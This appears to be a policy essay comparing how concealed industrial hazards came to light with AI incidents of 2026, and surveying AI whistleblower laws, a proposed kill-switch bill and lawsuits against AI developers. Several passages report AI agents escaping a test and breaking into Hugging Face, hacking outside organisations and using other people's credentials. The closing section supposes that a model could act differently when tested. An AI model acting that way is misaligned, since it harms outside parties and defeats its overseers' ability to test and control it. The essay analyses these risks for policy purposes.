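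The AI Act also requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents, which it defines by their consequences, such as death, serious damage to property or disruption of critical infrastructure. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) cites reports that the AI Office has asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about agents that hacked outside organisations. Legal experts disagree about whether the act applies to those incidents.

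New York took a simpler approach than California. Its RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, leaves whistleblower protection to an existing law that covers reports of "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". LawAI notes that this can include significant harm to a single person. In May 2026, Connecticut passed protections for employees who work on frontier models, according to Faegre Drinker's *Connecticut's AI Responsibility Act Brings New Rules for Developers and Businesses* (2026).

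State AI laws may not last. President Trump signed an order in December 2025 directing the attorney general to challenge state AI regulation in court. SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, is suing over a California law that makes developers summarise their training data, arguing that the requirement violates its freedom of speech. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that legal experts fear an appeals court ruling could weaken many other disclosure rules, even if SpaceXAI loses. Judges might treat SB 53's duty to report accidents differently from a duty to describe training data, but SB 53 also requires companies to publish safety plans.

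Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. The bill would protect employees and contractors who tell federal officials, Congress or their employer about a substantial and specific danger to public safety, and it sets no minimum number of deaths. By mid-November 2026 Congress had still not regulated AI, according to ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026), although the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections may change that.

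Two members of the House introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI announced its role in the Hugging Face intrusion. The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to slow, suspend or shut them down, according to Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026). The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown in a "loss-of-control scenario", which *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers* (Rozen, 2026) describes as a model taking a risky action its developer did not intend.

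The bill excludes events during testing. That makes sense for tests in a sealed environment, since developers run them to provoke misbehaviour and should not face a shutdown order when they succeed. But the Hugging Face intrusion, which preceded the bill by days, also began in a test. The bill might not cover it if an agent that has escaped onto the internet still counts as being in testing. Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, argues that kill-switch proposals leave dangerously unclear who decides, what they would shut off and when that would be justified.

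### The lawsuit of 12 November 2026

On 12 November, four non-profit groups filed a lawsuit in San Francisco against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business. The groups are Public Citizen, the Heat Initiative, the Irreplaceable Education Fund and the Alliance for Secure AI. They want an injunction, a court order that would bar the companies from developing or deploying systems more capable than their best ones on the day of the lawsuit, and from letting AI conduct or direct research into more capable AI by itself, according to Hetzscholdt (2026), in *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX*.

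The groups rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets private plaintiffs seek an injunction against unlawful or unfair business practices. They also argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with public health or with people's use of property. Their evidence was already public. It consists largely of the companies' own statements, such as Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's estimate of a one in four chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly". It also includes incidents from 2026, such as one in which OpenAI agents allegedly got into an Australian government healthcare database.

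If the case survives, the groups could obtain evidence that is not public, such as test results, incident logs and emails about whether a model was safe to release. In California, plaintiffs can normally demand documents ten days after serving the complaint, and a motion to dismiss does not automatically stop them. Everyone who obtained such documents about vinyl chloride, the DC-10 or ranitidine did so through lawsuits brought by people who had been hurt, who believed they had been, or whose relatives had died.

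The groups first need *standing*, the legal right to bring the claim. The Unfair Competition Law requires a private plaintiff to have "suffered injury in fact" and "lost money or property" because of the practice. Fear of a future catastrophe does not meet this test. A state court applying it would not have to follow *TransUnion*, which limits the federal courts.

The groups say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threats from the companies' models. Their argument depends on a 2023 decision by the California Supreme Court, *California Medical Association v. Aetna Health of California Inc.* The health insurer Aetna had a policy of threatening in-network doctors who referred patients out of network, and the California Medical Association used staff time to respond, according to the law firm Horvitz & Levy. The court's opinion, written by Justice Evans, accepted that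 diverting resources in this way could count as lost money.

GMSR, another law firm, quotes the court's conditions. The organisation must have spent the money to further "a bona fide, preexisting mission" that the practice threatened, and the spending must be separate from the cost of suing. Aetna's policy was a single rule, and the association could point to the staff who had worked on responding to it. The AI plaintiffs have to connect their spending to particular practices at five companies. The companies may reply that these groups campaign about technology anyway, so the companies' models caused no extra spending. A judge could accept that for some plaintiffs and not others, and one plaintiff with standing might be enough for the case to continue.

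A group with standing could still lose. Hetzscholdt finds substantial evidence of control problems but considers this injunction much harder to justify, because regulators allow aircraft and medicines that nobody understands perfectly. A judge would also have to decide how to compare models' capabilities, and California courts can decline to decide complex questions of economic policy under this law. Lawyers interviewed for Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* were cautious about whether anyone can sue before a disaster.

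Meta declined to comment and the other companies did not immediately respond, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). Bot Mutiny found no ruling and no formal response from any defendant as of 13 November. It also mentions a separate lawsuit that accuses four AI companies of illegally agreeing to slow development. Some of the companies are defendants in both suits.

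States have an easier time suing because they act for the public. In September, Florida asked a judge to stop OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. In October, eight other states sued to bar the company from building self-improving models unless it can ensure that those models share human values. Both cases seek to restrict future models, but they are based on alleged past injuries. Florida's original June complaint concerned children whom ChatGPT had allegedly harmed, and the eight states allege that it coached users to hurt themselves or others.

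### Which routes need harm first

The table sets out when each legal or voluntary route can begin and who would see the information.

| Route | Does harm have to come first? | Who sees the information |
|---|---|---|
| Company's incident report under SB 53 | Usually; deception by a model is the exception | State officials |
| Employee's report of catastrophic risk under SB 53 | No, but the expected harm must pass the threshold | Managers, the attorney general or a federal authority |
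| Report of a breach under the EU's AI Act | No | The company or authorities, and the public in limited cases |
| Company's serious-incident report under the EU's AI Act | Yes | The AI Office and national authorities |
| Shutdown order under the AI Kill Switch Act, if passed | No injury needed, but the model must already have acted | Homeland security officials |
| The non-profits' lawsuit | The plaintiffs must have lost money or property | The parties, and the public unless a judge seals the documents |
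| Evaluators inside the company | No | The company, then the public after any redactions |

Regulators can also demand documents without finding a victim. The FTC sent such demands to OpenAI and Anthropic on 14 October 2026, according to an Axios report that Bot Mutiny cites. The demands followed the summer's incidents, though a regulator could in principle send one based on an employee's tip. The FTC generally keeps the documents confidential while it investigates, so the public might not see them unless the agency brought a case.

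An official also has to understand the warning. Ganz and Koch cite a survey by Koch's organisation, the AI Whistleblower Initiative, in which every respondent from the frontier developers had little or no confidence that the government would understand and act on their concerns. People who distrust officials may be more likely to answer such a survey. California's attorney general has since announced plans to hire an AI expert.

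## The cases compared

This section compares eleven cases from the preceding sections by date. It adds seven more because they are among the best-known concealed hazards: asbestos, tobacco, leaded petrol, DuPont's PFAS chemicals, the General Motors ignition switch, the Boeing 737 MAX and the oil companies' climate research.

### Dates for the seven added cases

The danger of asbestos was in print long before the earliest known company letters about it. A British factory inspector described the dust's harmful effects in 1898. In 1900 a London doctor found asbestos fibres in the lungs of a textile worker who had died at 33, according to EcoWatch's *Asbestos Industry Knew and Kept Secret for Decades*. In the United States, *Toward an Asbestos Ban in the United States* dates the first compensation claim to 1927. The letters date from the 1930s and 1940s, and lawyers found them in the files of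 the manufacturer Raybestos-Manhattan during a lawsuit. A news report from November 1978, reproduced by Common Dreams (2024), quotes a judge who saw in them "a conscious effort by the industry in the 1930s to downplay" the danger, for fear of lawsuits.

Tobacco followed the same order. In 1950 Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill in Britain, and Ernst Wynder and Evarts Graham in the United States, published studies linking patients' lung cancer to heavy smoking. The best-known early internal warning is a 1953 review of cancer research by Claude Teague, a chemist at the cigarette maker R.J. Reynolds. In May 1994 *The New York Times* began reporting on internal papers from another manufacturer, Brown & Williamson, which a paralegal had secretly copied.

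General Motors (GM) began selling petrol containing tetraethyl lead, an additive that stops engines knocking, in February 1923. In October 1922 a chemistry professor had told the US Public Health Service that making the additive had already caused "several very serious cases of lead poisoning", as the historians Rosner and Markowitz report in *A 'Gift of God'?*. Other scientists warned GM directly, according to Kovarik (2005) in *Ethyl*. Workers making the additive began to die in September 1923. The hazard became public on 27 October 1924, when newspapers reported that men at a Standard Oil refinery in New Jersey were going violently insane. It is harder to date when the company papers surfaced, but by 1985 Rosner and Markowitz were quoting unpublished letters between the companies and the government.

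DuPont used C8, one of the long-lasting chemicals known as PFAS, to make Teflon. A letter in the archive ToxicDocs (2003) says that on 9 November 1961 the company's toxicology chief, Dorothy Hood, concluded that C8 enlarged rats' livers at low doses. In 1981 DuPont learned of birth defects in two of seven children born to exposed workers, according to EWG, an environmental advocacy group. The evidence came out through a lawsuit over dead cows. A West Virginia farmer sued in 1999, and in March 2001 the farmer's lawyer, Robert Bilott, sent regulators more than 100 documents obtained in discovery, The Intercept reported. By April 2003 EWG was petitioning the EPA about the company's findings.

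GM's ignition switch turned too easily. A knock could move the key out of the "run" position, which cut the engine and could stop the front airbags from inflating. Tests of a prototype had shown the weakness before production began in 2002, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York's *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges Against General Motors*. The first death GM acknowledged was on 29 July 2005 (ClickOnDetroit, *10 key events in GM's ignition switch recall*, 2014). GM disclosed the link to the airbags in February 2014, and its internal documents were public by the end of March (Michigan Public, 2014). A lawsuit over a fatal crash had led to the disclosure. An expert for the claimants took switches apart and found that GM had changed the design without changing the part number, according to the *Testimony of Anton R. Valukas* (2014), the lawyer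 GM hired to investigate.

The Boeing 737 MAX carried software called MCAS, which could push the aircraft's nose down repeatedly if a single sensor failed. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to a false activation in a simulator and found the result "catastrophic", according to CBS News. Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds* describes a November 2012 email about such a session. A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people aboard. Boeing described MCAS to airlines on 10 November, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee released an internal email about the sensor at a hearing on 30 October 2019, and the 2012 email in September 2020.

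Exxon's scientists warned executives about carbon dioxide starting in 1977, according to *Investigation Finds Exxon Ignored Its Own Early Climate Change Warnings* (Breslow, 2015). Inside Climate News published the internal records on 16 September 2015.

### The table

The last column names the main sources for each row's dates.

| Case | First internal warning | First identified victim | Hazard public | Internal evidence public | What triggered exposure | Main sources |
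|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vinyl chloride | August 1972 | Worker with cancer, 1961 | January 1974 | 2001 | Rare cancers at one plant | Maltoni; Creech, Johnson and Block; PBS |
| DC-10 cargo door | 1969 | Minor injuries, June 1972; deaths, March 1974 | July 1972 | March 1975 | Door lost in flight, then a crash | NTSB; Clyde & Co; *The New York Times* |
| Tokyo Electric, cracks | 1989 | None | August 2002 | September 2002 | Inspector's letter | TEPCO |
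| Tokyo Electric, tsunami estimate | 2008 | March 2011 | August 2011 | August 2011 | Inquiry after the flood | TEPCO; Okuyama |
| Volkswagen | May 2006 | None identifiable | September 2015 | January 2017 | University road tests | Department of Justice; EPA |
| Ranitidine | 1982 | None established | September 2019 | February 2023 | Pharmacy's laboratory test | MedPage Today; Bloomberg Businessweek |
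| Titan submersible | January 2018 | June 2023 | June 2023 | June 2023 in part, September 2024 in full | Implosion | US Coast Guard; Fortune |
| Uber test car | March 2018 | March 2018, five days later | March 2018 | December 2018 | Pedestrian's death | NTSB; The Information |
| OpenAI, flagged account | June 2025 | February 2026 | February 2026 | February 2026 | Shooting | The Decoder; Bloomberg Law |
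| OpenAI, agents | May 2026 | None | July 2026 | August 2026 | Alarm at Hugging Face | OpenAI; Hugging Face |
| Microsoft image generator | December 2023 | January 2024 | January 2024 | March 2024 | Fake images online, then an insider's letters | CNBC; 404 Media |
| Asbestos | 1930s | Factory workers harmed by 1898; textile worker, died 1900 | 1898 | 1978 | Sick workers, then a lawsuit | European Environment Agency; EcoWatch; Common Dreams |
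| Tobacco | 1953 | Lung cancer patients, by 1950 | 1950 | 1994 | Hospital studies, then a leak | Doll and Hill; Wynder and Graham; *The New York Times* |
| Leaded petrol | 1922 | September 1923 | October 1924 | By 1985 | Refinery deaths | Kovarik; Rosner and Markowitz |
| DuPont's PFAS | November 1961 | Children born by 1981 | 2001 to 2003 | 2001 to 2003 | Lawsuit over cattle | ToxicDocs; EWG; The Intercept |
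| GM ignition switch | By 2002 | July 2005 | February 2014 | March 2014 | Lawsuit over a death | U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York; ClickOnDetroit; Michigan Public |
| 737 MAX | November 2012 | October 2018 | November 2018 | October 2019 | Crash | Aviation Week; House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure |
| Oil companies' climate research | 1977 | None identifiable | By 1977 | September 2015 | Reporters with company papers | Breslow |

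### Two counts

The hazard became public before any identified victim in five of the 18 rows: Tokyo Electric's cracks, Volkswagen, ranitidine, OpenAI's agents and climate research. In those five rows, and no others, the internal evidence also became public before any identified victim.

The counts match because none of those five hazards has an identified victim. In the other 13 rows, both the hazard and the internal evidence came out after someone had been hurt. But in ten of those 13, someone inside the organisation had been warned before the first identified victim. In the other three, vinyl chloride, asbestos and tobacco, people were already ill when the earliest known internal warnings appeared.

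Several rows could reasonably go the other way:

- Asbestos counts as after victims because the inspector who made the danger public in 1898 was describing harm that the dust was already doing. If only an individual's death counts, the hazard became public two years before the textile worker died.
- The DC-10 counts as after victims because of the minor injuries over Windsor. If only deaths count, the hazard became public 20 months early.
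- The Titan counts as after victims because almost nobody read the countersuit filed in 2018. If a document in a court file is public, both the hazard and part of the internal evidence came out nearly five years early.
- GM's switch counts as after victims because the link to the airbags stayed secret until 2014. But reporters who test-drove the Chevrolet Cobalt had stalled it by bumping the switch with their knees, and questioned GM about this in June 2005, a month before the first death, according to Insurance Journal (2014).
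- Tokyo Electric's tsunami estimate was secret, although the government forecast behind it had been public since 2002.
- The images made with Microsoft's tool humiliated a real person but caused no physical injury. If only physical injury counts, this hazard had no identified victim.

Deciding all six of these generously would raise the first count to 11 but the second only to seven, because only the Titan and Microsoft rows would change in the second. In the asbestos, DC-10, GM and tsunami cases, outsiders knew something about the danger in time but did not know what the company knew.

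A stricter reading would remove the Exxon and Volkswagen rows, lowering both counts to three. Exxon's scientist James Black told executives in 1977 that there was already "general scientific agreement" about the cause of warming, according to the Inside Climate News series in The Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist*, so the danger itself was never hidden. Exxon also replied in 2015 that its researchers' conclusions had always been within the scientific mainstream. Volkswagen's extra pollution was probably killing people while the software was still secret, even though nobody can name them.

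These figures are not rates for concealed hazards in general. The worked cases were chosen because each surfaced by a different route, and the added ones because they are famous, which usually means many people died. Two companies, OpenAI and Tokyo Electric, account for four rows. The table necessarily omits hazards that nobody ever exposed. Early exposure would look normal if the table included the 2025 recalls with no reported injuries, and very rare if it included a few more industrial diseases.

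The same problem affects the delay between the last two dates. For hazards that became public after 2000, the internal evidence followed within about three and a half years, compared with decades for asbestos, tobacco and vinyl chloride. Courts and reporters may have become quicker, but the table also omits any recent hazard whose papers are still secret.

### Were the victims easy to recognise?

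Asbestos is a good test of this explanation because its dust causes both a rare cancer and a common one. Mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen, is very rare. According to *Pott and the prospects for prevention*, a doctor in Kimberley, South Africa, noticed that patients whose supposed tuberculosis did not respond to treatment all came from the same direction. Biopsies soon identified 16 mesotheliomas. Lung cancer is much more common. A 1935 report of lung cancer in one man with asbestosis attracted little attention, and the link was not proven until 1955, when a study showed that heavily exposed factory workers had died of lung cancer at ten times the normal rate.

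The GM case does not fit the explanation. A death in a car crash is obvious, but the cause may not be, and crashes kill people every day. In November 2007 the federal road safety regulator declined to open a formal investigation into the Cobalt's airbags because the failures did not seem more common than in similar cars, according to ClickOnDetroit. For about a year, leaded petrol does not fit either. Seven workers died at two plants before outsiders connected the deaths. Rosner and Markowitz recount that DuPont had considerable control over information at the hospital that treated workers from its New Jersey plant, and that a local editor told *The New York Times* the company suppressed news of the lead works.

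Recognisable victims also cannot explain why the hazards in the five early rows surfaced, because those cases had none. Such victims help explain how quickly a hazard surfaces once it is hurting people.

### Could outsiders measure the hazard?

Road tests exposed Volkswagen and a laboratory exposed ranitidine, but the lead in exhaust fumes was harder to detect without good instruments. Reliable ways to measure small quantities of lead became widely available only in the late 1960s and early 1970s, according to *Lead in Air, Soil, and Blood*. The geochemist Clair Patterson then documented how much had built up in the environment and in people, as *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation* describes. By then Americans had been burning leaded petrol for more than 40 years.

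The GM case also contradicts this explanation. Anyone could stall the car, and according to Valukas, people outside the company had connected the switch to the airbags by 2007, yet the recall came seven years later. The Tokyo Electric case contradicts it too, because no outsider could have looked inside the reactors, but the cracks became public before they hurt anyone.

A broader version fits better. In each of the five early rows, someone outside the company held evidence that the company could not alter: GE's inspection records, road measurements, ordinary tablets, Hugging Face's logs or the published science on carbon dioxide. The DC-10 showed that such evidence does not guarantee anyone will act in time.

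### Did a law require a report?

GM was required to report a safety defect to its regulator within five days but took about 20 months after its staff understood the airbag problem, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York. DuPont was required to report substantial chemical risks, and EWG argued that it broke the law by not reporting the birth defects and, in 1984, C8 in a town's drinking water. The EPA brought a case against DuPont in 2004, and the company settled for $10.25 million plus $6.2 million for environmental projects. Tokyo Electric reported its worst cracks but gave a false date.

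These three rows show that a duty to report is not enough. They are much weaker evidence of whether such duties work, since a company that reports promptly has concealed nothing and is left out of the table. The recall figures suggest that many companies do report before anyone is hurt.

Staff can sometimes keep a worrying result to themselves without breaking a rule. The House committee concluded that Boeing had not been required to share the 10-second simulator result with the FAA or its customers, but called withholding it "inconceivable and inexcusable", according to Business Jet Traveler. Boeing also kept quiet about a fault in a feature the FAA did require. It learned in August 2017 that a cockpit alert for disagreeing sensors did not work on more than 80 per cent of the fleet, but told the FAA and airlines only after the Lion Air crash.

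### Did an insider have a safe route?

Sugaoka's reporting route was unsafe because officials passed his name to Tokyo Electric, but the cracks still became public. The paralegal who copied the tobacco papers took a serious legal risk. Lochridge had a federal agency, a law against retaliation and an assigned investigator, but the Titan kept diving. All three cases count against the simple form of the explanation.

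Before both 737 MAX crashes, Ed Pierson, a manager at the Boeing factory that built the plane, warned senior leaders that the pace of production was endangering safety. According to the committee's report, he raised the matter with the head of the 737 programme, the general counsel, the chief executive and the board, none of whom responded adequately. Pierson acknowledged that he knew of no production fault that had contributed to either crash, so a faster response might not have saved anyone.

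Insiders seem to need someone who can check their claim and order a change. Protection from dismissal makes them more likely to speak, and its effect would show up mainly in cases where people stayed silent. The table includes few such cases, although the engineers who knew about Tokyo Electric's tsunami estimate may be one example.

### When the first victims are the disaster

Learning of a hazard from its first victims can still protect others if it injures people a few at a time, but not if it injures everyone at once.

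Suppose one product kills one person a week, and a factory has a 5 per cent chance each year of an explosion that would kill 1,000 people. Over 20 years, each would kill about 1,000 people on average. If someone recognises the pattern after the product's first 20 deaths, withdrawing it could save nearly all the others. The factory would produce no early group of victims to notice. Ten years without an explosion would be weak evidence that the factory was safe, because that would happen about 60 per cent of the time even with a 5 per cent annual risk.

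Vinyl chloride, asbestos, tobacco and PFAS caused harm gradually. Gradual harm serves as a warning only if people recognise it. When a disease takes 20 years to appear, thousands more people may already be developing it by the time the first cases are seen. Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist, said in a 1925 speech that lead poisoning from petrol would develop "so insidiously" that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public and the government noticed, according to *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century*. By 1930 about 90 per cent of American petrol contained lead, and leaded petrol stayed on the market until the 1980s.

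The DC-10, GM's switch and the 737 MAX lie in between, because each failure was sudden but could happen again. After the first accident, someone had to fix the fault in time to protect later passengers. After the Lion Air crash, Boeing told pilots to follow an existing procedure, and neither its first bulletin nor the FAA's emergency order mentioned MCAS. Boeing gave a fuller description days later, but the aircraft kept flying. On 10 March 2019, 132 days after the first crash, a second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia and killed 157 people.

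The tsunami estimate belongs at the sudden end. So does the Titan, on a small scale, because OceanGate had only one such vessel and its first fatal failure killed everyone aboard. In both cases, the warning had to come from a calculation, an inspection or a near miss, because no earlier victim could have provided one.

### Will smaller AI harms come first?

So far the AI cases fall mostly in the middle. Uber's cars had dozens of minor collisions before one killed Elaine Herzberg, and her death stopped the tests. The shooting in Tumbler Ridge killed several people at once, but it led OpenAI to disclose that it had relaxed its rules for contacting the police, which may prevent another attack. Microsoft's image generator could harm one person at a time. OpenAI's agents caused repairable damage in the break-in at Hugging Face, so that incident resembles the DC-10's emergency over Windsor, without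 the injuries.

The dangers that most concern AI safety researchers would cause harm suddenly. California's definition of a catastrophic risk, for example, covers only mass harm from a single incident. A rule that allowed action only after victims appeared would be useless against such a hazard unless smaller harms of the same kind came first.

There are good reasons to expect mild AI failures to appear before severe ones. Developers release models one after another, each usually somewhat more capable than the last, and run them in huge numbers. If failures occur at random and mild ones are 1,000 times as common as severe ones, the chance that a severe failure comes before any mild one is about one in 1,000. The events of 2026 fit this expectation. Agents swapped messages on wikis, used other people's credentials and broke into a company before anyone linked them to a death.

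The argument depends on failures being random, and a capable model's might not be. A model that can tell when developers are testing it could behave well until misbehaviour was likely to succeed. Mild failures would then be missing from the record for the same reason that Volkswagen's cars passed their laboratory tests. Nobody has shown that a current model is doing this, but the test results for Claude Mythos 5.2 make the possibility harder to dismiss.

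Some abilities may also cause no harm until they pass a threshold. A series of models could give faulty advice on making a biological weapon without hurting anyone, until one gave advice that worked. The first successful attack could then be very large. Failures can also be correlated, because thousands of copies of one model share the same flaws. Unlike a faulty switch in one car, which kills the people in that car, a fault in a widely used model could, on the same day, affect every organisation that runs it.

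Even if smaller harms come first, people have to recognise them as warnings of something larger. OpenAI's staff missed three chances to see such warnings before the Hugging Face intrusion. They could easily have treated each event as an ordinary fault, as GM's engineers treated the stalling. According to Valukas, GM's staff did not realise in 2004 and 2005 that the airbags in a stalled Cobalt would not inflate.

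The time available for a repair may also be short. Twenty months passed between the Windsor and Paris accidents, and 132 days between the two 737 MAX crashes. An AI developer may be training a more capable model before it has finished investigating the last one's failure, whereas an aircraft with a known fault does not become more powerful while engineers work on it.
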